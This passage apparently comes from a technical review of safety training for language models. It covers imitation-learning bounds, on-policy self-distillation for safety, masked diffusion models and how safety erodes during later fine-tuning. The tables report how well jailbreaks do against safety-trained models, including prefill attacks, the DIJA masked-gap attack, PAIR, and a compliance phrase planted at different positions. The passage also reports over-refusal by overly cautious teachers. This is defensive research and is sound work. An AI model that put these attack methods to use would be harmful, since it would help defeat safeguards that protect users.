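Researchers in imitation learning met this problem with robots and game-playing programs, where a learner copies an expert and each action changes the situation it faces next. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give bounds for two ways of training. Let $T$ be the number of steps, each with a cost of at most 1, and let $J$ be the expected total cost. If the learner $\pi$ has an error rate of $\epsilon$ in the situations that the expert $\pi^*$ reaches, then

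$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \epsilon T^2.$$

The square appears because a mistake can happen at any of the $T$ steps and can spoil all the steps after it. If $\epsilon$ is instead the error rate in the situations that the learner itself reaches, then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,\epsilon T,$$

where $u$ is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards.

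For a response of 100 tokens and an error rate of 1%, the $\epsilon T^2$ term is $0.01 \times 100^2 = 100$. The total cost can't exceed 100, so this bound guarantees nothing. With $u = 1$, the $u\,\epsilon T$ term is $0.01 \times 100 = 1$.

Actual performance can fall between the two. Suppose a model should keep repeating the same symbol. It copies the previous symbol but switches to another one 1% of the time, and switches back equally rarely. Given the correct previous symbol at each step, it makes one mistake per 100 on average. When it continues its own text, it goes on copying the wrong symbol after each switch. A formula that Ross and colleagues quote for a problem of this kind gives the expected number of mistakes:

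$$\frac{T}{2} + \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon} \approx 29.$$

The linear bound helps only if the model can correct its mistakes. In the worst case, $u$ is as large as $T$, and the bound is no better than $\epsilon T^2$. A model that starts a harmful answer can still stop, but it can't take back dangerous instructions that the user has already read.

To train on the learner's own situations, Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger:

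1. Train the learner on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the learner act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of them.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain the learner, and repeat from step 2.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that training only on expert data with the usual log loss can also achieve linear rather than quadratic growth. Their proof assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and that the learner can represent the expert exactly and uses the same parameters at every step. Most text has several good continuations, and for experts that vary their choices, quadratic growth is unavoidable in general. However, performance hardly depended on length in simplified experiments on language generation, so exposure bias may do less damage in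 practice than the older bound allows. Neither analysis covers prefills, because both assume that the learner writes the whole response.

### Scheduled sampling and its flawed target

*Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio et al., 2015) applied the idea to text. At each position in a training sentence, the network receives either the true previous token or one it has sampled itself, chosen at random. Either way, it must predict the true next token. The probability of receiving the true token starts at 1 and falls during training. BERT's 80-10-10 rule also mixes clean and corrupted context and takes its targets from the original text.

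On a photo-captioning task, scheduled sampling raised the BLEU-4 score, which measures overlap with human captions, from 28.8 to 30.6. Using random words instead of the network's own gave 29.2, so realistic mistakes helped more than random ones. A network that received only its own tokens from the start scored 11.2, because it never had enough correct context to learn the task.

Scheduled sampling has a flaw that more data can't fix, as Huszár showed with sequences of two tokens. Suppose half the captions in a dataset are "black cat" and half are "white dog". The network samples "black" when the true caption is "white dog", and training then teaches it to write "dog" after "black". Let $q$ be the probability of keeping the true first token. Once the network predicts first tokens correctly, its best prediction after a first token $z$ is

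$$Q(x_2 \mid z) = q\,P(x_2 \mid z) + (1-q)\,P(x_2),$$

where $P$ is the distribution in the data. At $q = 0.5$, the network should write "cat" after "black" only 75% of the time. A quarter of its captions would be "black dog" or "white cat", which never occur in the data. As $q$ approaches 0, the best strategy is to ignore the first word altogether. Huszár suspected that the method had done well in practice because training stopped before it reached this point.

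Recovery examples avoid the flaw because a refusal is still the right continuation after a harmful opening. DAgger avoids it because the expert gives a new answer for each situation. A developer who corrupts a context therefore has to check that the original target still fits it.

### Correcting the text that the model wrote

On-policy distillation applies DAgger's idea to language models, with a second model, the teacher, in place of the expert. *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?* (2026) credits a general version to Agarwal and colleagues in 2023. It works as follows:

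1. The student, which is the model in training, writes a response $y$ to a prompt $x$.
2. The teacher reads the response and gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. The updated student writes new responses, and the process repeats.

In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model with some extra text $c$ in its prompt, such as a worked example or safety instructions. The student doesn't receive this text, so it has to learn to respond as if it had. One version of the loss is

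$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_S(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t})\,\big\|\,p_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right],$$

where $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities. Anthropic's honeypot training also used an instruction and then removed it, but there the instructed model wrote the whole response. In self-distillation, the student writes the response and the teacher only corrects it.

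Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, tested how much this difference matters. Qwen2.5-7B chose the right software tool for 42% of requests on its own and for all of them when its prompt included a demonstration, so the model with the demonstration was a good teacher. Training the student on its own responses worked better than training it on responses written by the same teacher, so the advantage didn't come only from the teacher's quality. Training on the student's own responses took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. On science questions, a 3-billion-parameter model did worse with this method than with ordinary fine-tuning because it was too weak a teacher to make good use of the demonstrations.

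### Results on safety

Those experiments measured skill at tasks, while *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* applies the method to safety under the name OPSA. The teacher receives a safety instruction for harmful prompts and an instruction that encourages helpfulness for harmless ones. To choose the safety instruction, the researchers measured how often each of 30 candidates turned an unsafe response into a safe one. They then trained each of three models with three of the candidates, whose rates ranged from 9% to 78%. In every model, candidates with higher rates led to less harmful responses after training. A developer can therefore compare instructions with little compute before training a model.

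In *EOPSA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of safety training on the same models. The table gives the average rate of safe responses on four tests and of needless refusals on two others.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B: safe | Needless refusals | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B: safe | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 0.2% | 45.2% | 1.4% |
| Another model's responses | 88.3% | 22.8% | 92.0% | 29.2% |
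| Own responses, collected once | 79.5% | 2.6% | 70.4% | 4.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 83.7% | 13.4% | 85.4% | 8.2% |
| Standard self-distillation | 83.5% | 6.8% | 75.6% | 5.4% |
| OPSA | 88.7% | 10.6% | 93.4% | 12.6% |
| EOPSA | 91.2% | 6.2% | 96.1% | 14.6% |

Training on another model's responses made both models much safer, but they also refused about a quarter of the harmless prompts. Standard self-distillation was 4 to 5 points safer than training on the model's own responses collected once, despite using far less data, but it caused somewhat more needless refusals. Standard self-distillation and OPSA differ by more, up to 18 points. Both train on fresh responses from the student, so this gap must come from something else, such as the teacher's instructions or the amount of data. The training target also mattered a lot in Anthropic's advice data, where training on Claude's own first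 drafts was far less effective than training on its rewritten answers.

A self-teacher has to continue whatever the student wrote, and Liu and colleagues found that it steered the response back to safety less often as the student's text grew longer. The teacher thus has the same prefix mismatch that it is supposed to correct. EOPSA therefore begins with responses of at most 128 tokens, and allows longer ones only once the teacher steers at least 75% of them back to safety at the new length. On Qwen3-1.7B, this schedule gave 86.1% safe responses, compared with 82.8% with a fixed limit of 1,024 tokens. Training only on tokens relevant to safety, about seven per response, raised the figure to 91.2%.

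The teacher can also be too cautious. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, gave a teacher a set of safety principles and used it to train the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-4B. The model's safety score on one test rose from 68.6% to 99.5%. But in direct comparisons on another test, a judge preferred its answers for helpfulness only 25% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. When asked how circuses train elephants, the original model described the methods and criticised them, while the trained model began by refusing. The principles had made the teacher's answers short and cautious, and training exaggerated this. Developers should therefore read the teacher's answers to harmless prompts before they train on its corrections.

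### Whether on-policy training forgets less

Fine-tuning on a new task often damages other abilities. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's responses with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on general-knowledge questions raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on them by 11.1 points but lowered its average score on other tasks by 38.5 points. Reinforcement learning raised the general-knowledge score by 14.6 points with no loss on the other tasks. Those tasks included two safety tests, but the published average combines them with mathematics and other tests.

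Chen and colleagues traced the difference to on-policy data. Models trained with reinforcement learning forgot little, even without the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, and so did models trained with a simpler algorithm. But the responses have to come from a recent version of the model. When Qwen-2.5-1.5B trained on correct responses it had written before training began, it lost 14.0 points on other tasks, slightly more than the 11.9 it lost with the larger model's responses. Collecting new responses at the start of each pass over the data removed most of the forgetting and takes less compute than sampling at every step.

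Distillation results are less consistent. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) trained a small Qwen model to behave like a larger one with a safety system prompt. The on-policy version did better on the safety test than training on fixed responses, and about 4 points better on unrelated medical questions. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that its method, SDPO, balanced learning a new task and keeping old abilities better than GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. But when Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models on a series of tasks in *Denser ≠ Better*, SDPO caused more forgetting than GRPO and sometimes collapsed altogether. They attribute these failures partly to a loop in which teacher and student reinforce each other's errors. A frozen teacher, like the one in OPSA, should make such a loop less likely.

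### Harmful states that the model rarely reaches

A model that nearly always refuses hardly ever writes a harmful opening, so on-policy training gives it very little practice at recovering from one.

Suppose a model begins a harmful answer to 0.1% of harmful prompts. Sampling 2,560 responses to such prompts would yield about three harmful openings, whereas about 1,280 of the 2,560 safety examples in Qi and colleagues' recovery training had one. Collecting 1,280 from the model would take roughly 1.3 million responses, and more as training made harmful openings rarer. Learning to recover would also gain little, because even perfect recovery would lower the model's average failure rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. The linear bound doesn't cover prefill attacks, because its $\epsilon$ is an average over the situations that the learner reaches by itself, and an attacker with a prefill can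 put the model in a harmful situation every time.

The clearest evidence comes from the Llama model that Peng and colleagues trained with ordinary reinforcement learning for comparison with RECAP. It responded safely to nearly all harmful prompts, but much less often when its reasoning began with unsafe text. *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) provides weaker evidence. Its on-policy method cut average attack success from 4.6% to 1.5% on Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 3.8% to 3.5% on Llama-3-8B. Llama may have made too few mistakes to learn from, but it also trained at a tenth of the learning rate, and Qwen3-4B improved despite starting even lower, at 2.9%.

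A developer can estimate whether training on a model's own outputs will be enough by sampling a few thousand responses and counting each kind of failure. If a model needlessly refuses 10% of risky-looking harmless prompts, 10,000 training responses to such prompts will include about 1,000 refusals to correct. Early in safety training, harmful answers are also common enough to correct. Qwen3-1.7B gave unsafe responses to nearly half of the harmful requests before training. DAgger keeps these early situations in its dataset, whereas on-policy distillation normally discards them. A developer could save harmful partial responses from early versions of a model and use them as realistic openings for later recovery training.

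Developers have to insert rare states into training themselves if users can prefill responses, if outside text can enter the model's reasoning, or if a single failure would do serious harm. This also works together with on-policy training, as in RECAP, where the developer inserts the bad opening and the model generates everything after it.

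## Deciding which masked-encoder results apply to autoregressive models

Developers who insert harmful openings into training data have to decide how many examples to leave clean. BERT's 80-10-10 rule also mixes clean and corrupted input to reduce a mismatch between training and use, but it solves a different problem. Most of the numbers from masked encoders don't apply to models that generate one token at a time.

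### One recipe with opposite purposes

Corruption creates the mismatch in BERT, and Devlin and colleagues mixed in other tokens to limit the damage. In safety training, the mismatch already exists because ordinary safety data lack the harmful openings that occur in use. Corruption adds these openings to the training data, and the clean examples preserve the model's behaviour when there is no harmful opening.

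The earlier bound $R_{\text{use}} \le C \cdot L_{\text{train}}$ makes the contrast more precise. Suppose harmful openings make up a share $a$ of the contexts in use and a share $c$ of those in training, and the two distributions otherwise match. The smallest $C$ that works is

$$C = \max\left(\frac{a}{c},\; \frac{1-a}{1-c}\right).$$

If $a$ is 1% and half of the training contexts are corrupted, $C$ is 1.98. If none are corrupted, no finite $C$ exists because harmful openings are missing from training. The same is true if all are corrupted, because ordinary contexts are then missing. For the mask symbol, $a$ is 0 and $C$ is $1/(1-c)$, which is lowest when nothing is corrupted. BERT needs masks only because the network would otherwise copy its input.

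This calculation is an inference, and it doesn't give the best corruption rate. It assumes the training loss is fixed, but changing the mixture changes how well the model learns. An attacker can also use a harmful opening every time, which makes $a$ equal to 1 for their requests.

### A test for results from masked encoders

Before relying on a result from a masked encoder, a developer can ask five questions about the original experiment and the planned training:

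1. Does the corrupted context occur when people use the model?
2. Can the model use the text that comes after the corruption?
3. Which tokens count towards the loss, and what are their targets?
4. Does the mixture vary tokens within a sequence, or whole examples?
5. Will the model train further on clean text before anyone uses it?

If an answer differs between the two settings and the result depends on it, the result is only a hypothesis in the new setting. The table applies the questions to BERT and to the two main ways of training on bad openings, recovery examples and RECAP. Its last column shows which effects were measured and which are only inferred from how the methods work.

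| Question | BERT | Recovery examples and RECAP | Basis for thinking the difference matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted context occurs in use? | No | Yes | Measured separately in each setting |
| Text after the corruption available? | Yes | No | Inferred |
| Where does the loss fall? | On 15% of tokens, including all corrupted ones | Only on tokens after the corruption | Inferred |
| What does the mixture vary? | Tokens in each sequence | Whole examples | Inferred |
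| Clean training afterwards? | Usually | Often not | Measured for general ability, not for safety |

The second question affects the reason for masking tokens. BERT has to hide its targets because it attends to tokens on both sides of them. An autoregressive model attends only to tokens on the left, so the next token is already hidden, and masking some of the input only makes the context less informative.

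BERT's unchanged tokens also have no clear counterpart in autoregressive training. If BERT were trained with mask symbols alone, it would never make a prediction at a position that holds an ordinary word. An autoregressive model does this at nearly every step, so it doesn't need a share of tokens left unchanged.

The best masking rate is unlikely to carry over to autoregressive models either. When Wettig and colleagues varied the corruption and prediction rates separately, they got the best MNLI score, 86.9, by corrupting 5% of tokens and predicting 40%. A masked encoder normally can't get this benefit, because corrupting fewer tokens also leaves fewer to predict. An autoregressive model can predict every token no matter how few are corrupted, so neither 15% nor 40% is a natural default. Wettig and colleagues also expected masking rates to work differently in models that combine an encoder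 with an autoregressive decoder.

Computing the loss on corrupted positions, as BERT does, could train an autoregressive model to write harmful text. BERT can do this safely because the target at each corrupted position is the original word, but a harmful opening has no harmless original to use as the target. If a recovery example has 100 harmful tokens followed by a 50-token refusal, and the developer computes the loss on all of them, two thirds of the loss terms reward the model for writing the harmful text.

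### Why 80-10-10 and 50-50 measure different things

BERT's 80-10-10 rule divides the tokens to be predicted within each sequence, so nearly every sequence is corrupted, and even the unchanged tokens have masks around them. RECAP's 50-50 split divides whole safety prompts, so half of them contain no corruption.

The two ratios look very different when measured in the same unit. BERT corrupts almost 100% of sequences, while RECAP corrupts 50% of safety prompts, or 20% of all prompts. By token, BERT's corruption rate is 13.5%, while RECAP's depends on how much the model writes after each 500-word prefill. Setting a safety mixture to 80-10-10 would therefore not usefully reproduce BERT's conditions.

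The results for BERT and RECAP look more alike when training is fully corrupted. BERT did worse on named-entity recognition when trained with mask symbols alone than with the mixture. Peng and colleagues' RECAP produced a less safe model when every harmful prompt was prefilled than when half were, but that model was still safer than one trained with no prefills.

The models also lacked different kinds of training, BERT in predicting words it could see and RECAP's model in beginning its own reasoning. Fine-tuning on ordinary text fixed most of BERT's problem. A short final training run on clean prompts might do the same for RECAP, but this is only a prediction.

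RECAP also has a baseline without corruption, which BERT lacks. Without prefills, RECAP is ordinary reinforcement learning, so Peng and colleagues could measure whether corruption helped at all. Because BERT has no such baseline, its ablation can only compare kinds of corruption.

### Autoregressive models trained on masked text

Some researchers have put masks into the input of autoregressive models, which keeps BERT's kind of corruption but changes the attention and the loss. *Towards Better Few-Shot and Finetuning Performance with Forgetful Causal Language Models* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2022) tests this on versions of PaLM, Google's autoregressive model. At each step, the method hides some earlier tokens by blocking attention to them, so the model never receives a mask symbol. The paper also tests a version with an ordinary mask symbol. The table gives the average scores of one-billion-parameter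 models on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests.

| How earlier tokens are hidden | No examples in the prompt | One example | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | 55.7 | 55.3 | 67.0 |
| Mask symbol | 57.4 | 57.0 | 68.5 |
| Blocked attention | 59.2 | 57.9 | 68.7 |

Both kinds of masking helped. The mask symbol was 1.8 points worse than blocked attention when the model was used without fine-tuning, but only 0.2 points worse after fine-tuning. BERT showed the same pattern, with further training hiding most of the mismatch. This result is the best evidence that the fifth question also matters for autoregressive models. If safety training is the last stage before release, no later training will repair a mismatch it introduces.

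Liu and colleagues also recommend drawing the masking rate at random for each sequence. Random rates between 0% and 15% gave a score of 59.2 with no examples in the prompt, while a fixed 15% gave 55.6, about the same as no masking. They suggest a fixed rate creates a gap between training and use. But random rates up to 15% average only 7.5%, so the gain could come from masking less. A fixed 10% scored 58.2, higher than the 57.1 from random rates up to 10%.

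A fixed masking rate did work in *Mask-Enhanced Autoregressive Prediction* (Zhuang, Jia and colleagues, 2025), which replaced 15% of the input tokens with mask symbols and otherwise trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model in the usual way. After 200 billion tokens, the model found a fact hidden in a long text 98.2% of the time, compared with 87.1% for a model trained without masking. Its average on common-sense tests was 47.8, compared with 46.2. Retrieval scores vary a lot, and the unmasked model's fell from 65.9% to 52.8% between 40 and 60 billion tokens, but the masked model scored higher at all three training lengths.

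For fine-tuning, Zhuang and colleagues place a copy of each example after the original and mask part of the response in the copy, so the original information stays available. A masking rate of 10% worked best, raising accuracy on questions about several documents from 0.72 to 0.81. At 15%, the best rate in pretraining, accuracy was 0.71, slightly worse than with no masking. The best masking rate therefore differed between pretraining and fine-tuning, even within one method.

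The type of corruption matters as well. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained a 150-million-parameter model for many passes over the same 75 million tokens. Its lowest loss on new, uncorrupted text was 4.015 with ordinary training, 3.910 with 15% of the input masked, and 3.841 with 15% replaced by random tokens.

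Chen and colleagues give two possible reasons for the advantage of random tokens, but their results don't distinguish between them. The first is that the mask symbol never appears when the model is used, and the second is that a wrong word is harder to notice than a mask. The second reason is weaker than it seems, because they drew replacements uniformly from the whole vocabulary, so most would have looked out of place. The gain also came from a setting where repeating the data made the ordinary model memorise it, so it is limited evidence about training on fresh text.

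Some designs avoid the mask symbol or make sure that it also appears when the model generates text. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) uses a padding token that other tokens can't attend to, because autoregressive models normally have no mask symbol. *MARS* (2026) trains an autoregressive model on clean text and on blocks of masks at the same time. To generate text, the model appends a block of masks and fills in several at once. Training on masks reduces the mismatch here because the model also sees them during generation.

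The studies by Liu, Zhuang and Chen show that an autoregressive model can benefit from damaged context, but they report no safety tests. Randomly hiding words gives the model no practice at stopping a harmful answer, and any safety benefit from random masking is a guess until someone tests it directly. Such a test would train copies of one model on plain refusals, refusals with random masks, recovery examples, and a combination, then measure ordinary refusals, resistance to prefill attacks, and over-refusal.

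### Span corruption and mixed denoisers

T5 has an encoder that reads damaged text and an autoregressive decoder that writes the missing pieces. Its training replaces short spans, three tokens long on average, with placeholder symbols. A recovery example is similar because the damaged text serves as context and the loss is computed on what the model writes next. But a model trained on recovery examples has to abandon the text it was given instead of filling in what is missing.

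UL2, a later Google model, trains on a mixture of denoisers that combines several kinds of span corruption with ordinary text continuation, so some of its training closely matches how people use a text generator. Liu and colleagues list SuperGLUE scores for both models alongside their own.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | No examples in the prompt | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
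| T5 | 11 billion | 1,000 billion | 52.5 | 89.9 |
| UL2 | 20 billion | 1,000 billion | 63.0 | 90.7 |
| PaLM, ordinary training | 8 billion | 180 billion | 61.6 | 80.7 |
| PaLM, blocked attention | 8 billion | 180 billion | 64.0 | 83.1 |

T5 was about 9 points behind the ordinary PaLM model before fine-tuning and about 9 points ahead afterwards. T5 was larger and had trained on more text, so neither its size nor the amount of training text can explain why it started behind. A likely reason is that training to fill gaps prepared T5 poorly for answering questions directly, and that fine-tuning then taught it the format. UL2 did not start behind, which fits the idea that mixing ordinary continuation into training preserves ordinary behaviour. But UL2 is nearly twice the size of T5, so we can't tell from the table how much the mixture contributed.

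These are the closest precedents for leaving part of a safety dataset clean, but they concern general ability. They don't show how much of the dataset should be clean, or whether a mixture of denoisers makes a model refuse more reliably.

### Models that use the mask symbol when they write

A masked diffusion language model starts from a response made entirely of mask symbols and fills it in over many steps, in almost any order. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) describes its training as BERT's with a random masking rate. The loss, as Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *A2D*, write it, is

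$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{masked}} \log q_\theta(x_i \mid \mathbf{x}_\lambda)\right],$$

where $\lambda$ is a rate drawn evenly from 0 to 1 and $\mathbf{x}_\lambda$ is the text with that share of its tokens masked. Dividing by $\lambda$ balances the rates. In a 100-token text, 20 masked tokens get a weight of 5 each and 80 get a weight of 1.25 each, so both versions count equally. Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models*, likewise derive an objective that is a mixture of ordinary masked-language-model losses.

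Masked diffusion models don't need an 80-10-10 rule to reduce the mismatch caused by the mask symbol, because high masking rates in training resemble the early steps of generation and low rates resemble the late ones. But they have other mismatches. According to *MDPO* (2025), the 8-billion-parameter model LLaDA trains on random masks, but during generation it chooses which tokens to keep by its confidence in them. *DSL-LLaDA* (2026) adds that the model's own wrong guesses become context that never occurred in training and that it can't correct later. This is a form of exposure bias, even though the model doesn't generate text from left to right.

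Attackers can also exploit the mask symbol. In an attack called DIJA, they write a harmful answer with masked gaps for the model to fill. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against LLaDA, its successor LLaDA-1.5 and another open model, Dream. A prefill attack on an autoregressive model fixes only the opening of the answer, so the model can still break off and refuse. That is harder under DIJA because the text on both sides of each gap is fixed.

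### How safety fails across writing steps

Left-to-right models write the start of a response first, but diffusion models can fill in tokens in other orders. Jeung and colleagues repeated the per-token test on LLaDA with 150 harmful prompts, following the order in which the model filled in tokens. The safety-trained versions differed strongly from the base model in the first few steps and much less afterwards, whether they filled in tokens from left to right, by confidence or at random.

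*Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of position by placing the phrase "Sure, here are the following steps:" in an otherwise blank 128-token response. The table gives attack success rates on StrongREJECT.

| Position of the phrase | LLaDA-8B-Instruct | Dream-v0-Instruct-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No phrase | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| Start | 93.9% | 74.1% |
| A quarter of the way | 51.1% | 20.5% |
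| Halfway | 38.3% | 5.1% |
| Three quarters of the way | 29.7% | 5.1% |

Text near the end can make masked models less safe because they attend in both directions and may not have written the text before it yet. In an autoregressive model, it could affect only the text that follows. Wang and colleagues conclude that early steps matter wherever the text appears, but the effect on Dream was small from the middle onwards. Developers should measure the effect of position on each model.

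In 98% of LLaDA's unsafe responses, a refusal word became a leading candidate at some point during decoding, but the model kept one in only 4.1% of them, compared with 98% of its safe responses. The proposed remedy changes decoding rather than training. It fixes a refusal word in place if the word stays likely for long enough in the early steps.

The evidence is less clear on exactly when this has to happen. Wang and colleagues fixed a refusal word at a chosen step and found that the benefit faded after about step 8 in the base models. But they intervened only if the word was the model's top choice at that step. If it was the top choice less often at later steps, part of the decline would come from fewer interventions.

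### Training diffusion models to stop anywhere

Jeung and colleagues' method, A2D, trains a diffusion model to stop at any position where harmful text would go. It uses 30,000 examples from BeaverTails, a collection of safe and unsafe answers:

1. It takes an example and masks a random share of the response.
2. If the response is harmful, the target at every masked position is the token that normally marks the end of a text.
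3. If the response is safe, including refusals of harmful requests, the targets are the original tokens.

For example, when "To break into a car" is visible and the later words are masked, the model learns to predict the end marker at each masked position. As in BERT, the loss is computed only on the masked positions, not on the visible harmful words. This is safe because the method has replaced the harmful targets at those masked positions. The safe examples preserve ordinary behaviour, as the clean examples do in RECAP.

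The table gives attack success rates for LLaDA on HarmBench requests. PAIR uses another language model to keep rewriting a request until the target model complies, and VRPO is a preference-training method related to DPO.

| Training | Plain request | PAIR | ReNeLLM | Prefill | DIJA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 14.6% | 77.5% | 56.5% | 69.6% | 82.9% |
| Refusal training | 5.0% | 65.4% | 41.7% | 65.8% | 79.6% |
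| VRPO | 2.5% | 32.3% | 19.2% | 9.0% | 45.0% |
| A2D | 2.1% | 12.3% | 16.7% | 1.9% | 1.3% |

Refusal training did little against prefills or DIJA, probably because masking parts of a refusal leaves only safe text visible, so the model still isn't trained on harmful context. A2D trains the model on harmful context at every masking rate. It did less well against ReNeLLM, which disguises the request instead of planting harmful text in the response. Training on recovery examples has the same weakness.

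Using the end marker as the stop signal mainly helps preserve the model's ability. When Jeung and colleagues used other tokens, DIJA still succeeded only 1.9% to 3.1% of the time, but scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were 55.3 to 60.5, compared with 63.2 for the end marker. The end marker may do less damage because models already write it repeatedly to fill unused space.

After A2D training, LLaDA's vulnerability to the PAIR attack still depends on the order in which the model generates tokens. PAIR succeeded 22.5% of the time when the model generated from left to right, 12.5% when it chose tokens by confidence, and 8.8% when it generated from right to left. Developers who let users choose the order therefore need to test each one.

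Over-refusal also depends on the test. A2D caused no refusals of the harmless prompts in XSTest that resemble harmful ones. On 70 long prompts of a similar kind, it raised LLaDA-1.5's compliance from 45.7% to 54.3% but lowered LLaDA's from 55.7% to 47.1%. Dream already refused most of them, complying with 14.3% before training and 12.9% afterwards.

An autoregressive model can't use A2D unchanged, because it doesn't fill gaps and can't attend to later text. Training the model to stop after harmful text of many different lengths is most likely to carry over, and recovery examples already do this. A developer could also try using the end marker as the target in those examples, instead of a written refusal. But A2D's results come only from diffusion models, so they don't show whether an autoregressive model would stop as reliably.

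## Keeping safe behaviour through later fine-tuning

Models are often trained further after safety training. Companies fine-tune chat models for their own tasks, such as summarising messages or answering medical questions, usually on harmless data. This can still make a model less safe, because it changes parameters that the model's refusals depend on. Developers can limit the damage by changing the prompts, the loss function or the data, and two of the methods work by deliberately making training differ from use.

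### How much safety harmless data removes

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on Alpaca and Dolly, two general instruction datasets with no safety-related questions. In all four combinations, the models fulfilled many more unsafe requests after fine-tuning. Training Llama on its own answers to the same questions reduced safety much less, so most of the loss came from the new answers rather than the training process itself. GPT-4o-mini became safer after similar tuning through OpenAI's service, probably because OpenAI adds its own safeguards.

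Fine-tuning on narrower tasks can also weaken safety. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on seven tasks. Increasing the learning rate tenfold made the loss of safety much larger in all three models and on most tasks. It usually improved task accuracy too, so a developer who chooses settings by accuracy alone may end up with the less safe model.

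Fine-tuning doesn't always leave a model less safe. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found that safety generally fell during the first one or two passes over the data and then improved. After five passes, two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before fine-tuning, and Qwen-3-4B was safer. Fraser and colleagues found no such recovery with longer training, so developers can't rely on it.

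In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) suggest why some harmless data damage safety more than others. In their experiments, ordinary harmless data had a fairly modest effect. The danger was greater when fine-tuning taught the model to answer requests it had previously refused, and the model learned this as a general change in when to refuse. On this account, the damage depends on which refusal boundary the data move, so using harmless data doesn't guarantee that the model stays safe.

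A developer can therefore run the original model on the task prompts before tuning and count the refusals. A high count suggests that tuning on those prompts could weaken the model's refusal of harmful requests. Data meant to reduce over-refusal carries the same risk, which is another reason to include similar-looking harmful prompts, paired with refusals, in the same training set.

### Tuning without a safety prompt and deploying with one

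Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* that tuning a model with the same prompt template it will have in use, which is the usual advice, can be the least safe choice. A prompt template is the fixed text around each user's message. They tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the GSM8K mathematics problems with one template at a time, then tested each model with every template. One template was plain, one came from the Alpaca project, and one added the safety prompt that Llama's developers recommend, which tells the model to be helpful but safe.

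The safety test was DirectHarm4, a set of 400 direct harmful requests in categories where fine-tuned models tend to fail. GPT-4 scored the responses for harm, and an attack counted as successful only if the response got the highest score. Each cell gives the attack success rate, followed by accuracy on GSM8K.

| Template in training | Plain template in use | Alpaca template in use | Safety prompt in use |
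|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 2.8% / 20.3% | 4.8% / 20.6% | 0.0% / 6.5% |
| Plain | 11.0% / 33.4% | 20.5% / 24.7% | 1.1% / 30.0% |
| Alpaca | 8.1% / 15.6% | 46.4% / 33.1% | 1.0% / 21.8% |
| Safety prompt | 6.8% / 31.6% | 18.9% / 31.0% | 18.1% / 33.5% |

For each template used at test time, the attack success rate was highest when the model had been fine-tuned with that same template. But using a different template was not enough to keep the model safe, since the model tuned with the plain template became less safe when tested with the Alpaca template. The reliable strategy was to fine-tune without the safety prompt and add it at test time, which Lyu and colleagues call Pure Tuning, Safe Testing (PTST).

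With the plain template in training, PTST was 3.5 points less accurate than using the safety prompt in both stages. Self-Reminder, a template that puts safety instructions before and after the user's message, did slightly better, with 0.2% attack success and 31.3% accuracy. Tuning with the Alpaca template and then switching to the safety prompt lowered accuracy by about 11 points, so the choice of training template also matters.

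The pattern held for other datasets and for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The next table gives attack success on DirectHarm4 with the safety prompt always in use. ChatDoctor contains medical conversations, and OpenOrca contains general instructions.

| Model and tuning data | Before tuning | Safety prompt in training | Plain template in training (PTST) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, GSM8K | 0.00% | 18.08% | 1.08% |
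| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K | 0.75% | 27.00% | 4.50% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, ChatDoctor | 1.05% | 3.75% | 1.50% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, OpenOrca | 0.75% | 21.50% | 2.50% |

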